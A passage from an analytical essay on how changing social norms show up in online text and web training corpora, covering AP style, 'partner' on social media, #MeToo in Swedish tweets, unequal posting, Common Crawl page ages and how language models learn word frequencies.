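AP's decision had extra influence because many other organisations follow its stylebook. In a threshold model, an organisation that waits for AP is responding to the choice of just one other organisation. The writer Lori Tharps, an early campaigner for the capital letter, complained to Poynter (2015) that journalists treated AP style "like the holy grail". David Lanham, who had led the change at Brookings, a research institute, in 2019, called AP "the big domino to fall" in an AP report that KSL.com carried.

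As with "Kyiv", the close dates don't prove that the press tipped, since the protests reached every newsroom in the same weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) called the changes snap decisions, noting that rapid changes of style are otherwise rare and that this one burdened nobody. Most plausibly, the protests lowered editors' thresholds, and each switch then raised the number of adopters to another editor's threshold. AP switched when only a handful of large outlets had done so, which suggests that the protests influenced its decision more than the number of adopters did. That number probably mattered more to the outlets that switched later.

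These dates show when organisations changed their rules, but they are little evidence of how often people in general write the capital. Outside the press, both forms remain in use. In a later update to its post, Grammarphobia (2011) found that nine of ten standard dictionaries accepted either form, while the tenth, Collins, accepted only the capital. In a newsroom that enforces its style, *g* in Amato and colleagues' equation is close to 1, and the new form takes over at once except among authors exempt from the rule.

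That makes the capital letter poor evidence of what individual journalists believe. Poynter (2021) reported a year later that some Black writers had been elated by the change, others ambivalent and some dismayed. The linguist McWhorter says in *Why I'm Not Writing "Black"* that he doesn't mind the capital but doesn't use it. AP kept "white" in lower case because, it said, white people generally don't share a history and culture (statement reprinted in Colorado Times Recorder, 2023). People were still objecting to that distinction in November 2026, when Buford (2026) asked in *Discrimination Against White?* whether it deepens the divisions it is meant to reduce.

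Researchers have to examine wording that no stylebook dictates to find out whether attitudes in the press also changed. In *News media in the US*, Abdur Rahaman (2022) compared 120 CNN and Fox News articles from 2020 and 2022. Both networks had adopted the capital in "Black", but their articles still often mentioned Black people in connection with violence. Nieman Lab's *A new report shows the impact of racial justice protests in 2020* (2022) describes a more encouraging study of crime reporting in three large American newspapers, which used less dehumanising language by the end of 2020. Reporters had more freedom in these word choices than in capitalisation, so the choices are better evidence of a change in outlook, though editors may have asked for them too.

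### "Partner" on Reddit and Twitter

*Using Sociolinguistic Variables to Reveal Changing Attitudes Towards Sexuality and Gender* (CH-Wang and Jurgens, 2021) studies acceptance of same-sex relationships in the United States through the words people use for their husbands and girlfriends on social media, where no editor chooses the wording. Some gay people say "partner" to avoid revealing the other person's sex. If only gay people said it, the word would reveal that they were gay, so some heterosexual people have deliberately adopted it.

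CH-Wang and Jurgens collected 73 million tweets from 2011 to 2019 and 14 million Reddit comments from 2013 to 2019. To exclude business partners, they counted only words that directly followed a possessive, as in "my partner" or "his spouse". "Partner" and "spouse" became more common on both sites, although gendered words such as "wife" and "boyfriend" remained the majority.

On Reddit, they could also compare forums by their members' likely identity. In forums mainly about heterosexual relationships, the share of gender-neutral words rose steadily. Its correlation with time was 0.98 when people wrote about their own partners and 0.92 when they wrote about other people's. LGBT+ forums, where these words were already more common, showed no significant trend. The majority was therefore adopting a minority's usage, which is less common than the reverse. These correlations measure how steady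 the rise was, not its size, so the change may have been small. A steady rise over six years also gives no sign of tipping, though the middle of an S-curve can look just as straight.

People chose these words freely, so the words are better evidence of changed attitudes than a house style is, though still indirect. CH-Wang and Jurgens warn that the mix of people using the forums may have changed, and "my partner" is also a convenient phrase for the growing number of couples who live together without marrying. Someone may also say "partner" because friends expect it.

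CH-Wang and Jurgens compared 6.7 million tweets from 30 states in the year before and the year after each state legalised same-sex marriage, allowing for national trends. "Wife", "husband" and "spouse" became more common, but "partner" did not. They suggest that gay couples felt safer using the traditional words after legalisation. Some of the increase may also have come from people who had just married. The tweets came from all users in each state, so it is hard to tell who changed their wording.

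References to people in general also became more neutral on both sites, with more "people" and "folks" and fewer "guys". The trends within individual groups of forums were weak, with correlations of −0.14 for men's forums and −0.38 for women's. "Dude" became more strongly associated with men, perhaps because people who wanted a neutral word now had others to choose from. CH-Wang and Jurgens had expected the word to lose that association as women used it more.

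### #MeToo and Swedish tweets

In October 2017, women around the world began describing their experiences of sexual harassment under the hashtag #MeToo. The hashtag's share of all tweets on Swedish Twitter rose from almost zero to 0.65% within a week, and had fallen to 0.03% by the following April. Moricz (2019), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms*, asked whether the movement changed how Swedes wrote about women and men in tweets on other subjects.

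Moricz took tweets containing the Swedish word for "he" or "she", masked that word along with names and obvious clues such as "mum" and "dad", and trained a neural network to guess the pronoun from the remaining words. The training tweets came from the year before, when words about sport usually pointed to a man and words about personal relationships to a woman. If the network guessed less accurately on later tweets, people had presumably moved away from the old stereotypes. Moricz removed tweets with #MeToo or related hashtags and compared the months before and after October 2017 with the same dates a year earlier.

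The program's accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points after #MeToo, a 1.9% drop from its earlier level. When the analysis left out the comparison to the previous year, the fall was only 0.3 points. With a stricter method of estimating the margin of error, the main result was significant only at the 10% level, and in some versions of the analysis accuracy had recovered by March.

Even this small effect may not mean what it seems to. About three quarters of the tweets were about men, so the program usually guessed "he". It was right about 96% of tweets about men but only 21% of those about women. Moricz also found that the share of tweets about women rose by 2.2 percentage points after #MeToo. Each extra tweet about a woman lowers the average, and together they would reduce accuracy by

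2.2% × (96 − 21) ≈ 1.7 points,

which is slightly more than the whole fall. Within each group, the changes were small and in opposite directions. The program became 2.0 points more accurate on tweets about women and 0.5 points less accurate on tweets about men, and these nearly cancel out once we allow for the larger number of tweets about men.

Swedish users therefore seem to have written about women more often, but not in less stereotyped ways. If anything, they described both sexes more as they had described women the year before. Moricz followed some users across the whole period and found that most of the fall came from the same people tweeting differently, so a change in who was tweeting is an unlikely explanation. Nobody imposed the new wording on them. The hashtag spread through the country in days, but the way people wrote about everything else changed only slightly afterwards.

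## Whose changes of view show up in online text?

Word counts give the most weight to the people who write the most. Relative to the population, a new view is therefore overrepresented in new text if those people hold it more often than others do, and underrepresented if they hold it less often.

### Who writes most of it

Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* examined 917 public accounts belonging to survey respondents over three months in 2021. The most active 25% of users produced 97% of the tweets. The median user in this group tweeted 65 times a month, and the median among the rest was zero. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments on South Korea's largest news site from 2008 to 2020. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of them. Commenting was most unequal on politics, and the inequality rose sharply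 during presidential elections.

These figures leave out people who read but never write, and there may be more of them than before. In *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports that 49% of British adults on social media post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. Ofcom changed its survey method in between, so it treats the fall as only indicative.

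Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* that inequality in posting and in reactions stayed broadly stable over time on X, YouTube and Gab. Even when the level of inequality is stable, different people can dominate different subjects. Heavy tweeters in Pew's survey were younger than other users, but The Media Leader's *Pew: one-third of tweets from US adults are political* reports that people aged 50 and over made up 24% of American adults on Twitter and wrote 78% of the political tweets. Per person, they wrote about eleven times as many political tweets as younger users.

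### From a share of people to a share of text

Suppose that a share *p* of people hold a new view, and that each of them writes *w* times as much as each other person. If everyone writes in line with their own view, the new view's share of new text is

*pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*).

If 10% of people hold a view and each writes five times as much as each person who doesn't, the view fills 0.5/1.4 of the text, or about 36%.

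| Share of people with the new view | Share of new text if they write five times as much | Share of new text if they write a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 2% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 98% | 64% |

In the first case, the view reaches half of new text when only one person in six holds it, and in the second, not until five in six do.

The formula multiplies the odds of a view (the share of people who hold it divided by the share who don't) by *w*. If the view spreads along a standard (logistic) S-curve, this moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. For example, if the view takes twenty years to rise from 10% to 90%, the text is about seven years ahead of opinion when holders write five times as much as non-holders, and about seven years behind when they write a fifth as much. A researcher with only the text could not tell these cases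 apart.

Online text can also change without anyone changing their view. If the 10% each write as much as anyone else at first, and a controversy then leads them to write five times as much, their share of new text rises from 10% to 36%.

### When readers mistake volume for numbers

Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) compare social media to a funhouse mirror, an argument Van Bavel explained in a PBS interview (Yang, Young and Vela, *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*). People with extreme political views post by far the most, so someone who reads one extreme post after another gets a false idea of what the average person believes. Van Bavel also described an experiment in which his team paid people to unfollow some of the most partisan accounts on X. The participants became less hostile towards the other party, and the effects lasted up to 11 months.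 This suggests that such accounts do influence their readers, though not necessarily by misleading them about how many people hold extreme views.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, measured how far people misjudge the number of users who post toxic comments. Earlier research had found that 3.1% of active Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, and that these accounts wrote 33% of everything on the site, toxic or not. Participants guessed that 38% of accounts had posted such comments and that those accounts wrote 38% of the content. They overestimated the number of accounts by a factor of twelve, though they were nearly right about the amount of text. The size of the error depends on how strictly "toxic" is defined. Under the loosest definition Lee and colleagues tried, 33% of accounts had posted something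 toxic, much closer to what participants believed.

*Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* distinguishes people who copy the behaviour they see most often from people who copy the behaviour that most individuals show. Heavy posting should mislead only the first group. In the bot experiment by Mønsted and colleagues, repeated messages from one account seemed to add little, which suggests that readers keep some track of sources. This is probably easier with a few familiar accounts than with many unfamiliar ones.

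If readers do judge by volume, a vocal minority can trip their thresholds early. Consider again a population whose thresholds have an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, where adoption normally stops at just under 1%. Now suppose that people judge adoption by its share of new text, and that adopters write three times as much as others. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(3*r*/(1 + 2*r*)), where *r* stands for *r*(*t*).

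This curve lies above the diagonal all the way up, and adoption passes 98% in nine steps. At the seventh step, about 7% of people have adopted the new practice, but it already makes up 18% of new text. The practice's share of text rises first here, and adoption then catches up because people believe the text.

A recent British case may be similar. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) traces discussion of mass deportations on X to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024, and argues that such apparent support influences political parties. But tracing where a discussion began does not show that its volume changed anyone's mind. A vocal minority can also put people off. Van Bavel warns that readers come to see their opponents as more extreme than they are and withdraw from them. In the experiment by Ehret and colleagues, people resisted an option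 they associated with the other party.

### The majority illusion

A minority whose members are unusually well connected can also look like a majority to someone who carefully counts people. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2016) gives an example with 14 people, three of whom have adopted a behaviour. In the first case, the adopters are the three best-placed people, and each of the other 11 sees that at least half of their contacts have adopted. In the second, three other people are the adopters, and nobody sees this. If everyone has a threshold of half, the behaviour spreads to the whole network only in the first case.

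The cause is that well-connected people appear on many other people's lists of contacts. An appendix to the preprint, Lerman, Yan and Wu's *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015), shows that the chance that a randomly chosen contact has adopted is

share of adopters × (adopters' average number of contacts ÷ everyone's average number).

The formula for unequal posting also applies to contacts. If 10% of people have adopted and each has five times as many contacts as a non-adopter, about 36% of contacts are adopters. If ties are otherwise random, someone with three contacts has a 29% chance that at least two have adopted, compared with 3% if adopters had no more contacts than anyone else. Because these contacts are separate people, they can provide the reinforcement that a complex contagion requires.

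Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which 5% had adopted a behaviour. In the most unequal networks, 60% to 80% of people could see a majority of adopters among their contacts. This "majority illusion" was strongest when well-connected people mostly had ties to poorly connected ones. In real networks of Twitter users, Enron emails and political blogs, up to 60% or 70% could see a majority when 20% had adopted. The researchers themselves assigned the behaviour to well-connected members, so their results show how common the illusion could be in these networks, but not that any real opinion was distributed this way. *On the Graph Theory of Majority Illusions* (2023) adds that the illusion can never affect a majority of members in some networks but can affect everyone in others.

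Lerman and colleagues suggested in the preprint that the illusion might explain apparently sudden shifts in attitudes, including attitudes towards gay marriage. But American support for same-sex marriage rose fairly steadily for more than a decade, so the illusion has little sudden change to explain.

### Views that leave little text

People who hide their preferences, as in Kuran's account of revolutions, leave little trace of them in public text. Most of the Saudi men whom Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed supported women working outside the home, but many rarely discussed it, so a researcher reading their posts would probably have underestimated their support. Fear of a permanent record may keep others quiet. In Ofcom's survey, 49% of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later, up from 43% a year earlier.

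Moderation can also remove text without changing views. Van Bavel says that 12 accounts were the source of over 60% of the misinformation about vaccines on Facebook during the pandemic, and that Facebook removed those accounts. By his figures, this could have cut the misinformation by more than half while almost everyone who believed it went on believing it. The filters that developers apply to crawled web pages remove still more text.

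Movements differ greatly in how much text they leave, and Black Lives Matter, an American movement against racism and police violence, has left a lot. Pew Research Center counted more than 44 million tweets with its hashtag, from nearly 10 million users, and over half of the tweets dated from May to September 2020. Twyman, Keegan and Shaw (2016), in *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia*, used 86,940 edits to 141 articles and discussion pages to study the movement's effect on English Wikipedia. They measured how long an article took to appear after each of 37 incidents in which African Americans died. The average was 361 days for incidents before 2014, 107 for those in 2014, and 51 for those from 2015 to April 2016.

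Part of that fall occurs because the data end in April 2016. The article on Rekia Boyd appeared 1,133 days after she was shot in 2012. No incident from 2015 could have shown such a delay by the time the data end, and any that received an article later are missing from the average. The number of articles is more convincing evidence, since incidents in the last 16 months led to 16 articles and those in the five years before 2014 led to 11. Editors also went back to earlier cases, creating the article on Boyd in the same week of 2015 as those on the death of Freddie Gray and the Baltimore protests that followed it.

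Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view and reliable sources, and Twyman and colleagues make no claim about whether the editors supported the movement. Wikipedia's coverage of the movement could therefore have changed greatly even if the editors' views did not. Twyman and colleagues suggest the coverage still helped the movement indirectly by making separate deaths look like part of a pattern.

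In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of ever larger language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) cite these findings as evidence that movements reshape the online text that such models learn from. They add that this text will miss poorly documented movements that get little media coverage. A campaign that works mainly through meetings and local radio could change many people's behaviour but hardly appear in a training corpus.

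### Writing about a norm without supporting it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "my partner is away" uses the word "partner", while someone who writes that "partner" sounds like a business term only mentions it. Similarly, a writer can endorse a norm, report that others follow it, quote a supporter or attack it, all with much the same vocabulary. A program that counts words treats these alike, so it would count the title of McWhorter's *Why I'm Not Writing "Black"* as a use of the capital letter, even though the title rejects it.

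Treating every use of a moral term as support for the norm behind it can produce a larger error as the norm becomes better known. Suppose 100 posts a month contain a new term, and 80 of them endorse the norm. A year later the term is in the news and appears in 1,000 posts a month, of which 300 endorse the norm, 300 report on it and 400 attack it. The number of posts containing the term has risen tenfold, but the number endorsing the norm has risen less than fourfold.

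Much online text also repeats or answers other people's words. Among the most active quarter of users in Pew Research Center's study, 14% of posts were original tweets, 49% were retweets and 33% were replies. A retweet may signal agreement, but a reply that contains a hashtag may well be an argument against it. Wikipedia's editors faced a related problem in deciding which protests belonged to Black Lives Matter. One asked whether a protest would count if the protester invoked the movement's name and a reliable source reported this without endorsing the connection.

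Researchers can train a program to classify what each text is doing, but it can confuse use and mention too. Kim and Noh trained one to recognise hateful comments, and added neutral sentences to the training data because they were concerned that it might otherwise flag harmless comments just for referring to a social group. Counting each author once, as Tucker and Jones did with Twitter bios, keeps heavy posters from being overcounted but still leaves out people who write nothing.

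The difference between using a term and only mentioning it matters most for disputed moral terms, because opponents and reporters write about them as well as supporters. Most people who write "Kyiv" are naming the city, so the difference matters least for spellings like this.

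## How long does a change in new text take to fill a training corpus?

A training corpus is drawn from the stock of existing text, so a new norm's share of the corpus lags behind its share of new writing. The delay depends on how old the text in the corpus is, which in turn depends on how developers collect text and what they discard.

### From web pages to a corpus

Many corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages, which adds a new snapshot of the web roughly once a month. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) lists C4, the Pile, RefinedWeb and RedPajama among the corpora that draw on it, and says that it also underlies the web text in GPT, Llama and other models. The archive holds over 300 billion pages but leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social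 Science* (2026) points out. A usage that starts behind a login reaches the archive only when people also write it on open pages.

The crawler saves whatever is at an address on the day it visits, whether somebody wrote it that morning or in 2005, so every snapshot favours old norms. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report 2.14 billion pages, about a third of them at addresses that no earlier snapshot had covered. That share ranges from 23% in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) to 36% in Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). These figures don't measure how much of the text is new, because a page the crawler hasn't saved before may be many years old, and an address it has already covered, such as a newspaper's front page, may hold text written that day.

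Developers usually pool many or all snapshots, according to *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a study of ways to keep models up to date. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model whose training data started from 104 snapshots dating from mid-2013 to late 2024. If they were evenly spaced and equally large, the average snapshot was nearly six years older than the last one, and its pages were older still. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano fit a model to the archive in which about 40% of sites form a stable core that the crawler captures every time, and the rest appear only in some snapshots. A page on a core site that nobody has edited since 2013 could therefore enter the pool dozens of times, which adds to the advantage of old norms.

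Removing duplicates can favor either the old norm or the new one. Deleting identical copies of an unchanged page helps the new norm. But a change of norm often alters only a few words on a page, so a program that deletes near-duplicates may keep the earlier version and discard the new wording. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, because comparing pages across months could delete those where a few key facts had changed. If the program misses near-duplicates, several old versions of the same page stay in the corpus. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found many near-duplicates that had not been removed, including documents that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

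Quality filters then discard most of the text. The filters in *Olmo 3* cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion by blocking certain addresses and rejecting pages that were very short, very long, repetitive or not in English. None of these rules uses a page's date. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, also found that average quality scores were nearly constant from year to year in two filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Filters therefore seem roughly neutral between old and new text, but these averages cover only pages that passed, so the filters may have rejected more pages from some years than from others.

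A list of banned words can still make a particular norm rarer in a corpus. C4, a cleaned version of the April 2019 snapshot, leaves out every page that contained a word from such a list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, and about a fifth of the words. It disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. A norm that spreads first in such text starts with a smaller share of the corpus than of the web.

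Finally, developers decide how much weight to give each source. Cheng and colleagues distinguish sources that people keep updating, such as Wikipedia, from news archives, which only grow, and books, which don't change. A recent copy of Wikipedia favours new norms because its editors revise old articles, while extra weight on books usually favours old norms. The Pile, a corpus from 2020, includes three copies of the March 2020 version of Wikipedia. The researchers found that models trained on the Pile best matched that month's articles, while a model trained on text without the extra copies best matched articles from an earlier date.

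Many newspapers have switched to new spellings early, but some no longer allow Common Crawl to collect their articles. According to Cheng and colleagues, Common Crawl has stopped collecting the *New York Times* and removed its articles from recent snapshots. Common Crawl also publishes a list of legal requests from other publishers. A corpus could therefore contain many *New York Times* articles from the years when it wrote "Kiev" and few that say "Kyiv".

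### How old is the text?

Few web pages carry a reliable date. In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) found that web servers sent a "last modified" date with only about 17% of pages. In a sample from September 2023, nearly nine in ten of these dates fell in 2023. For pages from the sample's two main days of crawling, over half of the dates matched the time of the crawler's visit to the second, apparently because the server put the page together on request. Such dates record when the server sent the page, so they can make older text look new.

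Dodge and colleagues dated pages in C4 differently, using the date when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, first recorded each address. From a sample of a million addresses, they estimated that 92% of pages dated from 2011 to 2019, roughly the decade before the snapshot, with a long tail of pages 10 to 20 years old. The Archive sometimes records a page many months after its creation, which makes the page look too new, while an old address may hold recently rewritten text, which makes the text look too old. The Archive had also recorded only about 65% of the addresses in C4.

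RedPajama, a corpus from 2023, shows that old text can outnumber a recent official copy. It includes all of Wikipedia as of March 2023, along with C4 and five web snapshots from 2019 to 2023. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, going back to April 2016, and matched the Wikipedia text in the corpus to the closest version. Over 80% of it came from versions older than 2023. They also found that a model trained on RedPajama best predicted the versions from around mid-2019, nearly four years before the official copy. The older versions came from the web snapshots, which held outdated copies of the same articles. Most Wikipedia articles change much less than these 5,000, so an old copy of a typical article would be less out of date.

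Developers have since built much larger corpora than C4 and RedPajama. In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues studied three newer ones: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. Their snapshots start in 2013 and end in 2025, 2022 and 2024 respectively. The researchers grouped pages by snapshot year and found that the mix of topics, the grammar and the meaning of the text drifted steadily away from 2013. The drift within one corpus could be as large as the difference between two corpora. Small models trained on a single year's pages predicted the pages of neighbouring years best. Each year's snapshots contain many older pages, so new writing has probably changed faster than these measurements suggest.

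Some of the drift comes from changes in which pages are collected rather than in how people write. The sharpest change in all three corpora came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to collect pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of sites in the corpora doubled or tripled that year. Li and colleagues, who worked with 114 monthly snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, found that the shares of news and Wikipedia both dropped sharply in 2017. A spelling used mainly by newspapers would have become less common in a corpus that year even if every newspaper had kept using it.

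### ChatGPT as a natural experiment

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 offers another way to estimate the age of the web, because very few pages could have contained chatbot text before then. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 and checked them with a program that detects AI writing. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of all pages showed signs of it. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

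The gap between the two figures comes from old pages. If a share *n* of the snapshot is newer than ChatGPT, and older pages contain no AI writing, then

0.35*n* = 0.10,

and *n* is 29%. However, the detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably by mistake. Allowing for the same error in older pages gives

0.35*n* + 0.01(1 − *n*) = 0.10,

and *n* falls to 26%. More than three and a half years of writing would therefore make up only a quarter to 30% of what the crawler found.

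This estimate holds only if pages with dates are typical of new pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web. News articles and blog posts probably have dates more often than shop pages do, and their writers may use AI more or less than those of shop pages. New pages would make up 47% of the snapshot if the true rate of AI writing among all new pages were 20%, but only 18% if it were 50%.

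The 10% may also be too low. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for AI text that detectors miss and excluding pages with very little text. At least about a third of English-only pages must then have been written or edited since ChatGPT's release. If half of these new or edited pages contained AI text, they would make up about two thirds of the total.

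### Four years or nine

We can turn such shares into a delay with a simple model of page ages. Suppose that the amount of text people write grows at a rate *g* per year and that old pages disappear at a rate *d*. The amount of surviving text of age *a* is then proportional to e<sup>−(*g* + *d*)*a*</sup>. In other words, ages follow an exponential distribution with a mean of

*T* = 1/(*g* + *d*) years.

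If both rates are 10% a year, the average page is five years old. The share of text written in the last *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>. If a norm suddenly jumps from nothing to 90% of new text, its share of the corpus after *t* years is

0.9(1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>).

Dodge and colleagues' figure for C4, 92% of pages from the last eight years or so, implies that *T* was a little over three years. The estimate from Pew Research Center's data, with 26% to 29% of pages newer than ChatGPT, implies 11 or 12. Visokay and colleagues' figure implies nine at most for English pages, and about three and a half if half of the new ones contain AI text. The table uses five years for a fairly young corpus and 11 for an old one:

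| Years since the norm changed | Share of corpus if *T* = 5 | Share of corpus if *T* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 57% | 33% |
| 10 | 78% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 75% |

The new norm passes half of cases after about four years in the young corpus and nine in the old one. Because older text remains in the corpus, the old norm still appears in a quarter of cases in the old corpus after twenty years, compared with a tenth in new text.

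Most norms don't jump overnight. If *F* is the new norm's share of new text and *C* its share of the corpus, the same model gives

d*C*/d*t* = (*F* − *C*)/*T*.

When *T* is five years, the gap between the corpus and new text shrinks at a rate of a fifth a year. If *F* rises slowly and steadily, as it did for the Spanish verb ending *-ra*, the corpus ends up about *T* years behind new writing. A short fashion has little effect on the corpus. If a usage fills 90% of new text for one year and then disappears, it peaks at about 16% of the corpus when *T* is five, or 8% when *T* is 11.

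The amount of text on a subject can change along with the wording. Russia's invasion in 2022 probably led to far more writing about Kyiv, nearly all of it after the press had switched to that spelling. If people start writing five times as much about a subject when the norm changes, the new norm would reach 29% of the text on that subject in the old corpus after a year, instead of 8%. A norm about a suddenly newsworthy subject can therefore fill its part of a corpus much faster than one would expect from the average age of web pages.

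### What would shorten the delay?

The calculation so far describes a single fresh snapshot. Pooling older snapshots lengthens the delay, and giving more weight to recent text shortens it. Li and colleagues tested several weightings on models that they updated month by month, including one that took half of each month's training text from the newest snapshot and spread the rest evenly over earlier ones. They also tried reducing the weight of older months exponentially. The next table applies similar rules to a whole corpus and gives the approximate number of years until the new norm passes half:

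| How the developer builds the corpus | *T* = 5 | *T* = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve years of snapshots, with every copy kept | 11 | 15 |
| Twelve years of snapshots, with one copy of each page | 9 | 13 |
| Half from the newest snapshot, half from twelve years of snapshots with every copy kept | 8 | 13 |
| Newest snapshot only | 4 | 9 |
| Newest snapshot, with text of age *a* weighted by e<sup>−*a*/5</sup> | 2 | 3 |

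The second row assumes that people write the same amount every year, that the crawler catches every page at least once, and that nobody edits a page after publishing it. Under these assumptions, removing duplicates shortens the time by only about two years, because the corpus keeps one copy of every old page, including pages that are no longer on the web.

Favouring recent snapshots can't bring the delay below the four or nine years of the newest one, which is itself full of old pages. To do better, developers have to weight text by when somebody wrote it. In the last row, five-year-old text counts 37% as much as text from today. The weighted ages are again exponential, with a new mean *T*′ given by

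1/*T*′ = 1/*T* + 1/5.

This cuts a mean of 11 years to about 3.4. But it requires a date for each page, and most web pages have no reliable date. News archives have dates, so a developer could more easily favour recent text there.

Developers also have reasons to keep old text. Li and colleagues found that models trained only on the newest snapshots got worse at predicting older web pages. More old text helped with mathematics, where the useful pages are mostly old, but hurt with PyTorch, a programming tool released in 2016. The best balance of old and new text can therefore differ by subject, and developers don't choose it with norms in mind.

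The leading laboratories do not publish their data mixtures, so nobody outside them can say which row of the table is closest to their models. Cheng and colleagues attribute such secrecy to competition. A company's announced training cutoff doesn't show which row applies either. For example, RedPajama's makers could truthfully date their Wikipedia copy to March 2023, although most of the Wikipedia text in the corpus was older.

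## How much of the training text must change before a model does?

A norm that suddenly appears in 90% of new writing can take four to nine years to reach half of a freshly collected web corpus. A language model trained on that corpus might shift gradually as the norm's share rises, or it might keep producing the old norm until the share passes a tipping point. Both can happen in one model, because learning how often people use a word and selecting which word to write are separate steps.

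### Learning a share, then choosing a word

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Suppose that writers use a new word in a share *p* of cases and the model gives it a probability of *q*. The average penalty is

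−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If "Kyiv" makes up 30% of cases in some kind of sentence, a well-trained model gives it a probability of about 30% there. Learning is therefore smooth, like the copying in Amato and colleagues' model of spelling.

The software that runs the model must then pick a word. If it always picks the likeliest one, it never writes the new word at 49% and always writes it at 51%. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warned that this could entrench the most common view. Software can also pick at random according to the probabilities, often after exaggerating the differences between them. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes *p* to

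*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / [*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>].

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. When there are two options, a temperature of 0.5 turns a probability of 30% into 16% and one of 70% into 84%. This is almost exactly the exaggeration that gave Pierrehumbert and colleagues' model a tipping point at 50%. A moral view takes many words to express, so its tipping point need not be at 50%, but low temperatures will usually favour the more common view.

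### Views that need the right prompt

The probability also depends on context, because who is writing, and where, helps predict what comes next. Suppose campaign newsletters make up 10% of the text on a subject and follow a new norm 80% of the time, while all other text follows it 5% of the time. The norm's overall share is 12.5%. The model follows the norm 80% of the time after a prompt that reads like a newsletter, and 5% of the time after one that clearly reads like something else. If newsletters grow to 30% of the text, the overall share rises to 27.5%, but the model still follows the norm only 5% of the time after the second prompt, and that rate will rise only if other writers follow the norm more often.

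A model can therefore contain a view that it rarely produces. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gives a small example from two models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. One produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented population statistics. After the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the second model wrote a birth notice. One sample of each kind is enough to show that the prejudice is there, but not how often it would appear.

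Current models behave similarly with national values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four of them to predict how a population would answer ten questions from the World Values Survey, which has for decades covered subjects such as religion, obedience and tolerance. The researchers placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of values, where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. Naming the country reduced this distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

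### When a small share teaches nothing

A model learns a pattern smoothly only if it has enough room to store it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it doesn't in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They then trained models with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values that store what a model has learned.

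A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share rose above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. Enlarging the model while keeping the share fixed produced a similar jump.

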